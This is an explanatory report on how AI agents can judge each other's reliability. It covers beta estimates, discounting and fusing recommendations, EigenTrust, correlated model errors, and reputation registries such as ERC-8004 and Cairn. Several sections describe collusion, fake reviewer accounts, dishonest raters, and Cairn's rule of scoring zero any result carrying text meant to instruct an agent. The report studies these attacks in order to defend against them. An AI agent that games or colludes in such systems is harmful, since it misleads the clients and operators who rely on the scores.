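| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% → 28% |
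| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% → 22% |

The first four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent when the teammate was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking less, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. That model also had the lowest score in every version of the game, and 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Its low scores depend on rules that penalise indecision, so they do not show that heavy checking is generally harmful.

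The models responded very differently to a single failure in the first game. Even after ten correct games, Gemini 3.1 Pro still checked as much as if it had no record of the teammate. Opus and GPT-5.1 kept part of their trust, and Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect teammate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet continued to spread theirs across the whole team.

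Failures could also undo trust that had already formed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, well above their averages with a teammate that never failed.

### Comparison with the beta model

The beta model broadly fits the behavior of the four models that learned to check a reliable teammate less. Its estimate of the teammate's reliability is 0.92 after eleven successes and 0.85 after one failure and ten successes, so an early failure should reduce trust but not eliminate it. Opus and GPT-5.1 fit this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro overreacted to an early failure. The beta model alone can't determine exactly how many checks to make, because that also depends on how burdensome checks are and how harmful mistakes are.

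The model also keeps a separate count for each partner, so one agent's failure should not lower trust in the others. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come closer to this than Opus and Sonnet. But checking everyone may still be rational in this game, because a volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part.

The clearest departure concerns the timing of failures. Chen ran three schedules of eleven games in which the teammate failed exactly twice. The table compares the beta estimate at the end of each schedule with the average share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at the teammate, counting only games in which it was right:

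| Games in which the teammate failed | Beta estimate | Beta estimate, λ = 0.9 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 37% | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 27% | 39% |

Without forgetting, the beta model gives a teammate the same trust whether it failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. With forgetting, it gives slightly more trust to the teammate that failed in games 1 and 2, because its second failure is older. Opus and Sonnet did the opposite and aimed far more of their checks at that teammate. A hidden Markov model could explain a strong reaction to two failures in a row, but under that model, nine correct games afterwards should have ended the suspicion.

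Chen suggests that the models carry trust from game to game as a compressed story, in which two adjacent failures by the scripted teammate, D, become "D is unreliable". This is plausible because their memory was a running written summary. But clustering changed only whom the models checked. Opus made 2.23 checks per game in total after adjacent early failures and 2.27 after scattered ones, and Sonnet's totals were also nearly equal. Opus also directed a smaller share of its checks at D after adjacent failures in the middle of the run than after scattered ones, so the timing of failures may matter as much to Opus as their clustering. The averages for the last two schedules include games played before the second failure, which probably makes the contrast look larger than it was.

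The samples were small, with ten runs for each failure schedule and five for the reliable teammate. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The differences between models are more useful as examples of how agents can respond to a record than as a guide to current products.

Other research finds that language models update imperfectly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that the models approximate Bayes' theorem well by default, but deviate from it in predictable ways even when prompted to follow it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' beliefs about their opponents in games departed further from Bayesian updating as the interaction went on. The beta model needs only two running totals and a division, so the firm could have an ordinary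 program keep B's record instead of relying on the assistant's memory.

An accurate estimate does not guarantee a good decision, though. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer than Chen's, on 324 simulated collaborations. Each collaboration had three steps, and the best action at each step could be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 per cent of the collaborations, while the other models did so in 57 to 82 per cent. For 24 of the scenarios, they also ran a version that supplied the exact probabilities a perfect Bayesian would have reached. With these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones.

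Some models also failed to collect useful evidence. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was slightly worse in the short term but provided information that improved later decisions. In one, an agent could rely on a single adviser's route and learn whether that adviser was right, or reserve two advisers' routes and learn only whether at least one had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative step in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku in none. The accounts assistant faces the same choice if it splits the invoices between B and another agent. If it learns only that the ledger does not balance, it cannot tell which agent's record to count the failure against, so it should get a separate total for each agent's matches.

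## Using other agents' recommendations

The assistant has no record of its own for C, the agent that converts currencies. B has given C ten jobs, and C did eight of them well. If B reports this and recommends C, the assistant can use B's experience, but it first has to judge B in a new role, as a recommender.

### Functional and referral trust

*Functional trust* is trust in an agent to do a task, and *referral trust* is trust in its recommendations about other agents. A good bookkeeper may be a poor judge of bookkeepers, because it has worked with only two or three or because it earns a commission for referrals. An auditor that has never converted currency may still judge currency converters very well. The assistant can therefore infer little about B's recommendations from its record of B's invoice matching, and it needs a separate record for them.

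Trust is not automatically transitive. *Why isn't trust transitive?* warns that if the assistant assumes it is, a trusted agent could add to the assistant's trust assumptions without the assistant's consent or even its knowledge. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) says a trustor may reasonably derive trust along a path if the last link is functional trust, every earlier link is referral trust, and the final task falls within the scope of every earlier link. In Jøsang's example, a woman relies on a friend as a babysitter, and the friend relies on a car mechanic. That alone gives her no reason to trust the mechanic with her child or her car.

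Recommendations should also rest on first-hand experience. If B formed its opinion of C partly by asking agent D, and the assistant asks D too, D's experience counts twice. If B knows C only by hearsay, Jøsang thinks it better for B to pass on the original recommendation unaltered, so that the assistant can judge the source. Some reputation systems, such as EigenTrust, follow chains of recommendations of any length and need other safeguards.

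### Discounting a recommendation

Suppose the assistant has followed 18 of B's earlier recommendations, and 16 turned out well. Its opinion of B as a recommender is then 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. B's opinion of C, from ten jobs, is (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). Jøsang's *discounting* operator combines the two. With subscript 1 for the assistant's opinion of B and subscript 2 for B's opinion of C, the assistant's opinion of C is

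belief = b₁ × b₂

disbelief = b₁ × d₂

uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂.

The last column of the table shows the number of jobs that would justify each opinion. The last row adds a second recommender, as reliable as B, between the assistant and C.

| Opinion of C | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Worth in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 10 |
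| The assistant's, through B | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.70 | 4 |
| The assistant's, through two recommenders | 0.427 | 0.107 | 0.467 | 0.66 | 2.3 |

Uncertainty grows with each agent a recommendation passes through, and the expected value moves towards the base rate of 0.5, which makes bad agents look more reliable. If C had done two jobs well and eight badly, B would expect it to succeed 25 per cent of the time, but the assistant, relying on B's recommendation, would expect 30 per cent.

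The formula also limits how much B can contribute. Even if B had used C a thousand times, the assistant's uncertainty could not fall below 0.2, so B's recommendation could never be worth more than eight jobs. This limit is sensible if the assistant doubts whether B's reports mean anything, but too harsh if B is only slightly careless.

Jøsang's formula remains in use and appears in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026). However, when Cerutti and colleagues compared several operators against known true values, one of their own discounting operators was more accurate than Jøsang's on both of their measures.

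### Combining recommendations

Suppose D also recommends C, with the same opinion of C as B has, and the assistant trusts D's recommendations as much as B's. After discounting, each recommendation is worth 3.2 successes and 0.8 failures. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, combine opinions by *fusion*. Under this method, the assistant adds the evidence if the opinions are independent and averages it if they rest on the same observations.

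| | Successes | Failures | Opinion of C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 3.2 | 0.8 | (0.533, 0.133, 0.333) | 0.70 |
| Two, from separate jobs | 6.4 | 1.6 | (0.640, 0.160, 0.200) | 0.74 |
| Two, from the same jobs | 3.2 | 0.8 | (0.533, 0.133, 0.333) | 0.70 |

If B and D have both read the log of the same ten jobs, adding their evidence wrongly counts those jobs twice, and an assistant that requires 0.72 would hire C because of that error. With ten such recommenders, it would credit C with 40 jobs' worth of evidence, although C has done only ten. Jøsang and colleagues compare this to asking several friends about tomorrow's weather when all of them have read the same forecast.

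Averaging is slightly too cautious here, because a second reader makes it more likely that the log does record eight successes. But the trustor should never be more confident than the ten jobs themselves justify, however many agents read the log. When two records partly overlap and the trustor knows by how much, Jøsang and colleagues average the shared part and add the rest. If B and D each saw ten jobs and five were the same, the assistant should count fifteen jobs.

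Two reports can also depend on each other because they arrive through the same agent. Suppose B passes on two colleagues' opinions of C, each based on ten different jobs, and B trusts both colleagues completely. If the assistant fuses the reports and then discounts the result for its doubts about B, its uncertainty about C is 0.27. If it discounts each report before fusing them, its uncertainty is 0.20. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) notes that the two orders give different answers. Fusing first is right in this case, because a dishonest B would make both reports worthless.

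### Weighing advisers by their record

The assistant's opinion of B as a recommender has to come from somewhere. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, base it on what happened after the adviser's earlier reports. In their model, a trustor starts with its own record of the trustee and asks advisers only if that record is too thin for a confident estimate. Each adviser reports a number of successes and failures, which the trustor adjusts as follows:

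1. It turns the report into an estimate. B's eight successes and two failures give 0.75. TRAVOS sorts estimates into five equal bands, and this one falls between 0.6 and 0.8.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions on which B gave an estimate in that band and the trustor then dealt with the agent in question. Suppose there were 20, and 14 went well.
3. It uses the beta model to calculate how likely it is that the true success rate on those occasions lies within the band. Here the answer is 0.69, which becomes B's accuracy score.
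4. It moves B's estimate towards 0.5, keeping only 69 per cent of the distance, and widens the spread around it in the same proportion. B's report shrinks from eight successes and two failures to about 3.3 and 1.1.
5. It adds the adjusted counts from all the advisers to its own.

If only eight of the 20 occasions had gone well, B's accuracy would be 0.04 and its ten jobs would count as about an eighth of one job. An adviser with no history starts with an accuracy of 0.2, so its report of the same ten jobs would count as 0.8 of a job. The adjustment also reduces large reports the most, which stops an adviser from outweighing all the others by reporting thousands of jobs.

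Teacy and colleagues tested their model, TRAVOS, in a simulation with 101 trustees and 20 advisers. Lying advisers reversed their estimates, reporting 0.1 instead of 0.9, for example. When half the advisers lied, TRAVOS did at least as well as an extension of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores reports far from the average, and TRAVOS improved as the trustor learned who was lying. When all the advisers lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5 for every trustee.

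Even when half the advisers were honest, a trustor that combined advice with its own experience sometimes made larger errors than one that used its own experience alone. This happened with only 10 past dealings per adviser, but not with 20. An assistant that already knows C fairly well should therefore be slow to consult advisers it has barely tested.

TRAVOS assumes that advisers' reports are independent and that the trustee treats all clients alike. If C takes more care over B's work than over the firm's, B's honest reports will look inaccurate, and the assistant will be right to discount them because they do not predict how C will treat the firm. The method also learns mainly from advice that the trustor follows. If B warns against C and the assistant avoids C, the assistant never finds out whether the warning was fair.

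### Trust and distrust in a large network

Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, tested chains of trust on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. The data contained about 841,000 marks among 132,000 users, and 85 per cent of the marks expressed trust. They hid one mark at a time and tried to predict it from the rest, using 81 combinations of methods. The best combination was wrong 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for always predicting trust. On a sample with equal numbers of trust and distrust marks, it was wrong 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for that baseline.

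The best method used *co-citation* as well as chains. In co-citation, if two users trust the same person, each may come to trust other people the other user trusts. Co-citation by itself predicted about as well as direct chains in the better set-ups, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that the assistant could look for agents whose past choices of supplier resemble its own, as well as following B's recommendations. But the experiment measured only whether a method could predict whom people *would* trust, so a method that correctly predicted trust in a popular fraudster would be counted as successful.

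Guha and colleagues tried three ways of handling distrust. The first ignored it. The second, *one-step distrust*, followed a chain of trust and accepted the last person's trust or distrust of a stranger. It never continued a chain past a link of distrust. The third passed distrust along the chain in the same way as trust. In one set-up that used only direct chains, the error rate was 12.3 per cent when distrust was ignored, 10.8 per cent with one-step distrust and 36.8 per cent when distrust was passed along. One-step distrust did best in all nine comparisons that used one of the two methods of combining chains, but results with the other method were mixed.

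Distrust does not chain as trust does, because distrusting an agent does not settle how to interpret its recommendations. Suppose the assistant distrusts B as a recommender, and B warns it against C. If B lies to damage its rivals, the warning counts in C's favour. If B is merely a bad judge, the warning means almost nothing. If the assistant thinks B's standards are too low, an agent that even B rejects must be very poor. Treating distrust as −1 and multiplying along the chain always counts the warning in C's favour, since two negatives make a positive. Guha and colleagues point out that this method can even imply that users distrust themselves, when a chain with an odd number of distrustful links returns to its starting point.

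Jøsang's discounting avoids the problem by turning distrust of the recommender into uncertainty. If the assistant's opinion of B is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and B reports that C did two jobs well and eight badly, the assistant's resulting opinion of C has an uncertainty of 0.92 and an expected value of 0.475. The assistant learns almost nothing about C from the report, which is the safest outcome unless it knows why B is unreliable.

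### Recommenders that make the same mistakes

Two recommenders from different companies may look independent but run on the same model or have read the same product description. Copies of one model can still have separate experience of C. If each has used C for ten different jobs, the jobs are separate evidence, but the copies don't judge them independently. If the model cannot spot an out-of-date exchange rate, every copy will record a success when C uses one. The assistant should therefore ask how each recommender checked C's work, as well as what it concluded.

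Different models also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

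Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An honest B could overrate C in the same way if both run on related models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured how strongly their errors correlated and applied a formula from survey statistics:

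effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

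*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. The same formula gives these effective numbers:

| Group | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language-model judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three language-model forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

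None of these studies involved agents recommending other agents, so the correlations may differ for that task. If nine recommenders were as correlated as Kohli's judges, the assistant could scale down their combined evidence as a rough correction. Nine recommendations worth four jobs each would then count as 8.7 jobs instead of 36, and the estimate for C would fall from 0.78 to 0.74.

Weighting advisers by their accuracy, as TRAVOS does, would not solve this problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using a standard method to estimate each judge's error rates, but these closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. In the test of Colombian law, the best model also beat a majority vote of 15 models, by 90.5 per cent correct to 84.3. The assistant would often do better by following its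 best adviser, or by finding one with a different kind of evidence, such as an agent that has compared C's rates with a central bank's.

### How language models choose whom to consult

To follow its best adviser, the assistant has to identify it, and language models are bad at this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one of which answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agent did not know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. They ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

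All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, mostly before they had enough evidence to choose, and stay with it. In many runs they chose the worse peer. Some wrong choices were inevitable because the two peers were hard to tell apart, and always using the worse one would mean only about five fewer correct answers in 50.

A classical algorithm called *upper confidence bound* did better. It gives less-tested peers a larger bonus. In the standard form, a peer's score is its success rate so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of tasks and n is the number given to that peer. If one peer has answered six of ten questions correctly and the other one of three, their scores are 1.32 and 1.64, so the algorithm tries the second peer next. An agent that compared only success rates would stay with the first and might never learn if the second had just been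 unlucky.

Choi and colleagues found the same habit in larger groups whose members consulted one another about harder questions. GPT-5 consulted one small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. The other two available models were also small, so this choice may have done little harm. In another test, ten copies of Qwen each held different documents, and the most useful peer changed from question to question. Agents that had the full history and were told to balance trying new peers against using good ones did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

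To fix this, the researchers had a separate program, instead of the model, pick the peer. The program used a bonus for uncertainty like the one above and features such as how much a peer's answer differed from the agent's own. This improved results, including GPT-5's. The firm could do the same with a short program that keeps a score for each adviser and sends some of the assistant's questions to advisers it has rarely asked.

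## Building and reading a reputation system

The assistant can ask B and a few other advisers about C, but it does not know most of the agents that have used C. A *reputation system* collects ratings from all those agents and publishes the result, so even a firm with no contacts can look C up before hiring it.

The builder of a reputation system must decide what users rate, who may rate, what evidence a rating needs, how to combine the ratings, whether every trustor sees the same score, and what the score will be used to decide. The auction site eBay made these choices for human traders, and *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes its early system. ERC-8004 is a standard for public AI agent registries that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures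 how agents use it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a shared store of agents' ratings.

| | eBay before 2003 | ERC-8004 | Cairn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users rate | Buyers and sellers | AI agents | Agents, tools and data sources |
| Who may rate | The other party to a completed auction | Anyone except the agent's owner or operator | Anyone with a key to the service |
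| Evidence a rating needs | The completed auction | None | None, but raters can give weak evidence less weight |
| How ratings combine | Users who gave a positive rating minus users who gave a negative one | Plain average | Beta model in which old ratings fade |
| Same score for every trustor? | Yes | No, the reader chooses which reviewers to include | Yes |
| What the score decides | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Agents with too little evidence drop out of recommendations |

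### What the choices involve

A single score for all of an agent's work can mislead. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine a client that needs a security audit of software handling $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with 92 per cent success, measured by automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging jobs, but it has also done 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, judged by human experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent, while a separate record for each kind of work favours the second. However, each separate record contains less evidence, so a new agent takes longer to build one up.

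eBay's rule about who may rate ties every rating to a sale. An open registry also admits useful outsiders, such as a monitoring service that checks every hour whether B is online but never hires it. Unfortunately, it admits B's friends too. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base run by many agents, takes a middle course in which newcomers start on low-stakes topics and earn the right to review others.

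Evidence varies in strength as well. Cairn's guidelines give a rating full weight if the rater used the agent and half weight if it only inspected it. Chishti and colleagues would rank checking methods from automated code analysis, the weakest, through automated tests to adversarial review by experts, the strongest. By that standard, a rating from a client that has rechecked 100 of B's matches should count for more than a rating from one that has only read B's report.

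The method of combining ratings can change which seller ranks first. eBay subtracts negative ratings from positive ones, which gives too much weight to volume: a seller with 2,000 positive ratings and 100 negative ones outranks a seller with 500 positive ones and no complaints. A plain average ignores volume, so a single perfect rating outranks a thousand that average 99 per cent. The beta model avoids both problems, but all three methods give careless and careful raters equal weight.

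### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks in which some members supplied fake files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, they weight each member's ratings by that member's own reputation. Each reputation therefore depends on the others, so they start with estimates and repeatedly multiply them by the matrix of ratings until they stop changing.

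Suppose agents B, C and D sometimes hire one another. Each agent rates each of the others by subtracting the number of bad dealings they have had from the number of good ones. It then replaces any negative result with zero and divides each result by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. This normalisation stops an agent from gaining influence by exaggerating its ratings.

| Rater | Good minus bad dealings | Normalised ratings |
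|---|---|---|
| B | C: 6, D: 2 | C: 0.75, D: 0.25 |
| C | B: 8, D: −3 | B: 1, D: 0 |
| D | B: 1, C: 4 | B: 0.2, C: 0.8 |

The designers also choose some *pre-trusted* agents, such as the founders of the network. A constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total score goes back to them in every round. The new score of agent j is

(1 − a) × (sum over all raters i of i's score × i's rating of j) + a × pⱼ,

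where pⱼ is j's share of the advance trust. Let B be the only pre-trusted agent and let a be 0.2. The formula then becomes

B = 0.2 + 0.8 × (C + 0.2 × D)

C = 0.8 × (0.75 × B + 0.8 × D)

D = 0.8 × 0.25 × B.

The calculation starts with the whole score at B and feeds each round's results into the next:

| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
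| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

After round 10, the scores no longer change at two decimal places. Kamvar and colleagues needed fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members. They compare the result to a walk through the network. If an inspector jumped back to B one time in five and otherwise moved between agents with probabilities equal to the ratings, it would spend 52 per cent of its time at B.

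Adding up the dealings would put C first with 10 points, ahead of B with 9 and D with −1. EigenTrust puts B first because much of C's praise comes from D, whose opinion counts for little. B would still lead C by 0.45 to 0.43 without any advance trust (a = 0).

The pre-trusted agents matter more when others collude. If C and D rated only each other and a were zero, B's score would fall to zero after one round and stay there. With a at 0.2, B would keep 0.20 and the pair would hold the other 0.80, because B has no other agent to rate. Pre-trusted agents are therefore much more useful when they also deal with other honest agents, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted agents must not belong to the colluding group.

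They tested the method on a simulated network with 63 good members, in which up to 70 per cent of all members were malicious. The malicious members always supplied fake files but did not know one another in advance. About 10 per cent of downloads were fake, mostly because good members made mistakes.

EigenTrust scores are harder to use than beta estimates. They are relative and sum to 1 across all agents, so the average score in a market of 1,000 agents would be 0.001. D's 0.10 therefore does not mean that D fails nine times in ten, and the assistant cannot use an EigenTrust score as the probability in Coleman's rule. Normalising also erases the difference between a bad agent and an unknown one, because C would give D the same zero if the two had never met. The method also assumes that agents that do good work give honest ratings, so it merges functional trust with referral trust. Kamvar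 and colleagues consider an attack in which some members supply only genuine files and use the reputation they earn to promote others that supply fakes.

### Personal scores and what they decide

Everyone who uses EigenTrust sees the same scores, but an agent can combine them with its own experience. If C gives the two equal weight, its personal scores are 0.76 for B and 0.05 for D. This protects C from an agent that treats C badly and everyone else well.

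*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a protocol for payments between agents, does without a common score. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it will trust another with. Suppose the assistant trusts D with €50 and D trusts B with €30. The assistant may then pay B up to €30 by that route, and more if other routes exist. A firm with no chain of trust leading to B cannot pay B anything. As a result, a newcomer can hire hardly anyone until somebody vouches for the connection.

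How clients use a score also affects what information the system can collect. When Kamvar and colleagues had every member download from the highest-scoring source, one member received almost all the requests it could answer. They preferred to choose sources at random in proportion to their scores, and reserved a 10 per cent chance for members with a score of zero. Chishti and colleagues propose using reputation to set an agent's access to data and the deposit it must risk on a job.

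### What happened in human markets

Resnick and colleagues tested whether a good reputation earns a seller more money. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under an identity with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He created seven seller identities with no ratings and paired similar lots. For each pair, he chose at random which lot to sell under the established identity and sold the other under a new one. He gave every buyer the same service, and he listed the two lots in a pair two weeks apart so that buyers would not notice the match.

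The analysis covered 198 pairs. The established seller sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new ones sold 56 per cent. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The effect was barely statistically significant. Part of it may also come from previous customers, who accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on the established seller's lots and 11 per cent on the new sellers' lots.

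A premium like this gives a seller a reason to behave well. Suppose B's reputation lets it charge €108 for a monthly job that would otherwise earn €100, and B could save €50 by guessing at the hard invoices. If clients found out and B lost its premium for seven months, it would lose €56, more than it saved by cheating. If B could restore its reputation in three months, it would lose only €24, and cheating would be profitable. Resnick and colleagues could not say whether eBay's premium was high enough to deter cheating, because they did not know how much sellers could gain by it.

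In a second experiment, the team gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings and compared them with new sellers who had none, using 35 pairs of lots. They found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Yet bad ratings did help predict later ones. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, compared with 0.7 per cent if the seller had none. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the details. An AI assistant can read every comment if it is instructed to look beyond the net score.

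Ratings can also be biased. Buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings*. Suppose B does 80 jobs well and 20 badly, and clients rate 60 per cent of the good jobs but only 20 per cent of the bad ones. B will have 48 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, so 92 per cent of its ratings will be positive, although its true success rate is 80 per cent.

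Rating standards can also slip over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labour market where the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. To test whether the work had improved, they trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comments. The comments became more positive, but the star ratings rose much more, and the researchers attribute over half of the rise to lower standards.

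For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers would not see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28 per cent publicly gave that worker four stars or more. Some told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others did not want to harm the worker. When the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, the private ratings started to rise too.

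Rating inflation reinforces itself, because a four-star rating does more damage as five stars become more common. In this market, a four-star rating went from the lower two thirds to the lowest 15 per cent, although its official definition didn't change. The assistant should therefore compare B's score with those of similar agents, not with the top of the scale. Software agents may not feel embarrassed about giving a bad rating, but an operator that depends on B for other work has the same reason as a human employer to stay on good terms with it.

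### A public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on all three up to May 13:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
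| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

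In total, there were about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the registrations were placeholders with no working service, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the market's size. Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October.

Reviewers can attach a proof of payment, but the standard does not require one, and at most 0.6 per cent of the ratings on any of the three blockchains included it. Because reviewers might have paid without attaching the proof, Xiong and colleagues also looked for any sign that reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment agents use there, and found it for only 6.2 per cent of them.

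They flagged reviewers as suspect when their accounts had received their first money from a common source. This suggests that one party controls the accounts but does not prove it, since a single exchange or platform might fund many unconnected customers. However, the flagged groups often worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels. Without the suspect ratings, about 6,000 of the 34,000 rated agents (3.5 per cent of all registered agents) would still have a rating.

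The remaining scores are also hard to average. The standard lets raters enter almost any number and label it as they like. Some entered revenue in dollars. Among those who used the label "review", some scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. If one client gives B 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, B's average is 45, even though both are satisfied.

The designers of ERC-8004 left these problems to outside services, which they expected to filter reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues found a few attempts at such services but no established ones. They recommend that the registry define a scale for each label, use medians or trimmed averages, limit each reviewer's influence and record which ratings have supporting evidence.

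### Cairn

Chard and colleagues built Cairn so that agents could check a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Their add-on for the coding agent Claude Code does this automatically. A small language model reads each request and part of the result, then gives a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) according to written guidelines. The guidelines require a score of 0 if the result contains text intended to instruct the agent.

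Cairn halves the weight of every rating every three days. It calculates a beta estimate from what is left, then pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

published score = confidence × estimate + (1 − confidence) × 0.5,

where n is the number of ratings remaining after the decay. Suppose B receives eight perfect ratings and two zeros on one day and none afterwards:

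| Days later | Ratings left | Beta estimate | Confidence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

By default, Cairn recommends only agents with a confidence of at least 0.3, so it would stop recommending B after nine days. This suits a web service that thousands of agents call every hour, but not month-end accounts, because ten ratings from one month's close would together count as a hundredth of one rating by the next. *Deliberative Curation* instead leaves an idle agent's estimate unchanged while the uncertainty grows.

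Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring on simulated agents that hired and rated one another. When raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.02 of their true success rates on average. Some dishonest raters gave every other agent the lowest rating, and others formed groups that praised their own members and ran down outsiders. Cairn coped with both while dishonest raters were a minority, but as their share approached half, it began to rate nearly all the honest agents as unreliable. An attacker that can easily create identities may have little trouble reaching a majority. Cairn also caught 95 per cent of agents that worked well at first and then turned bad.

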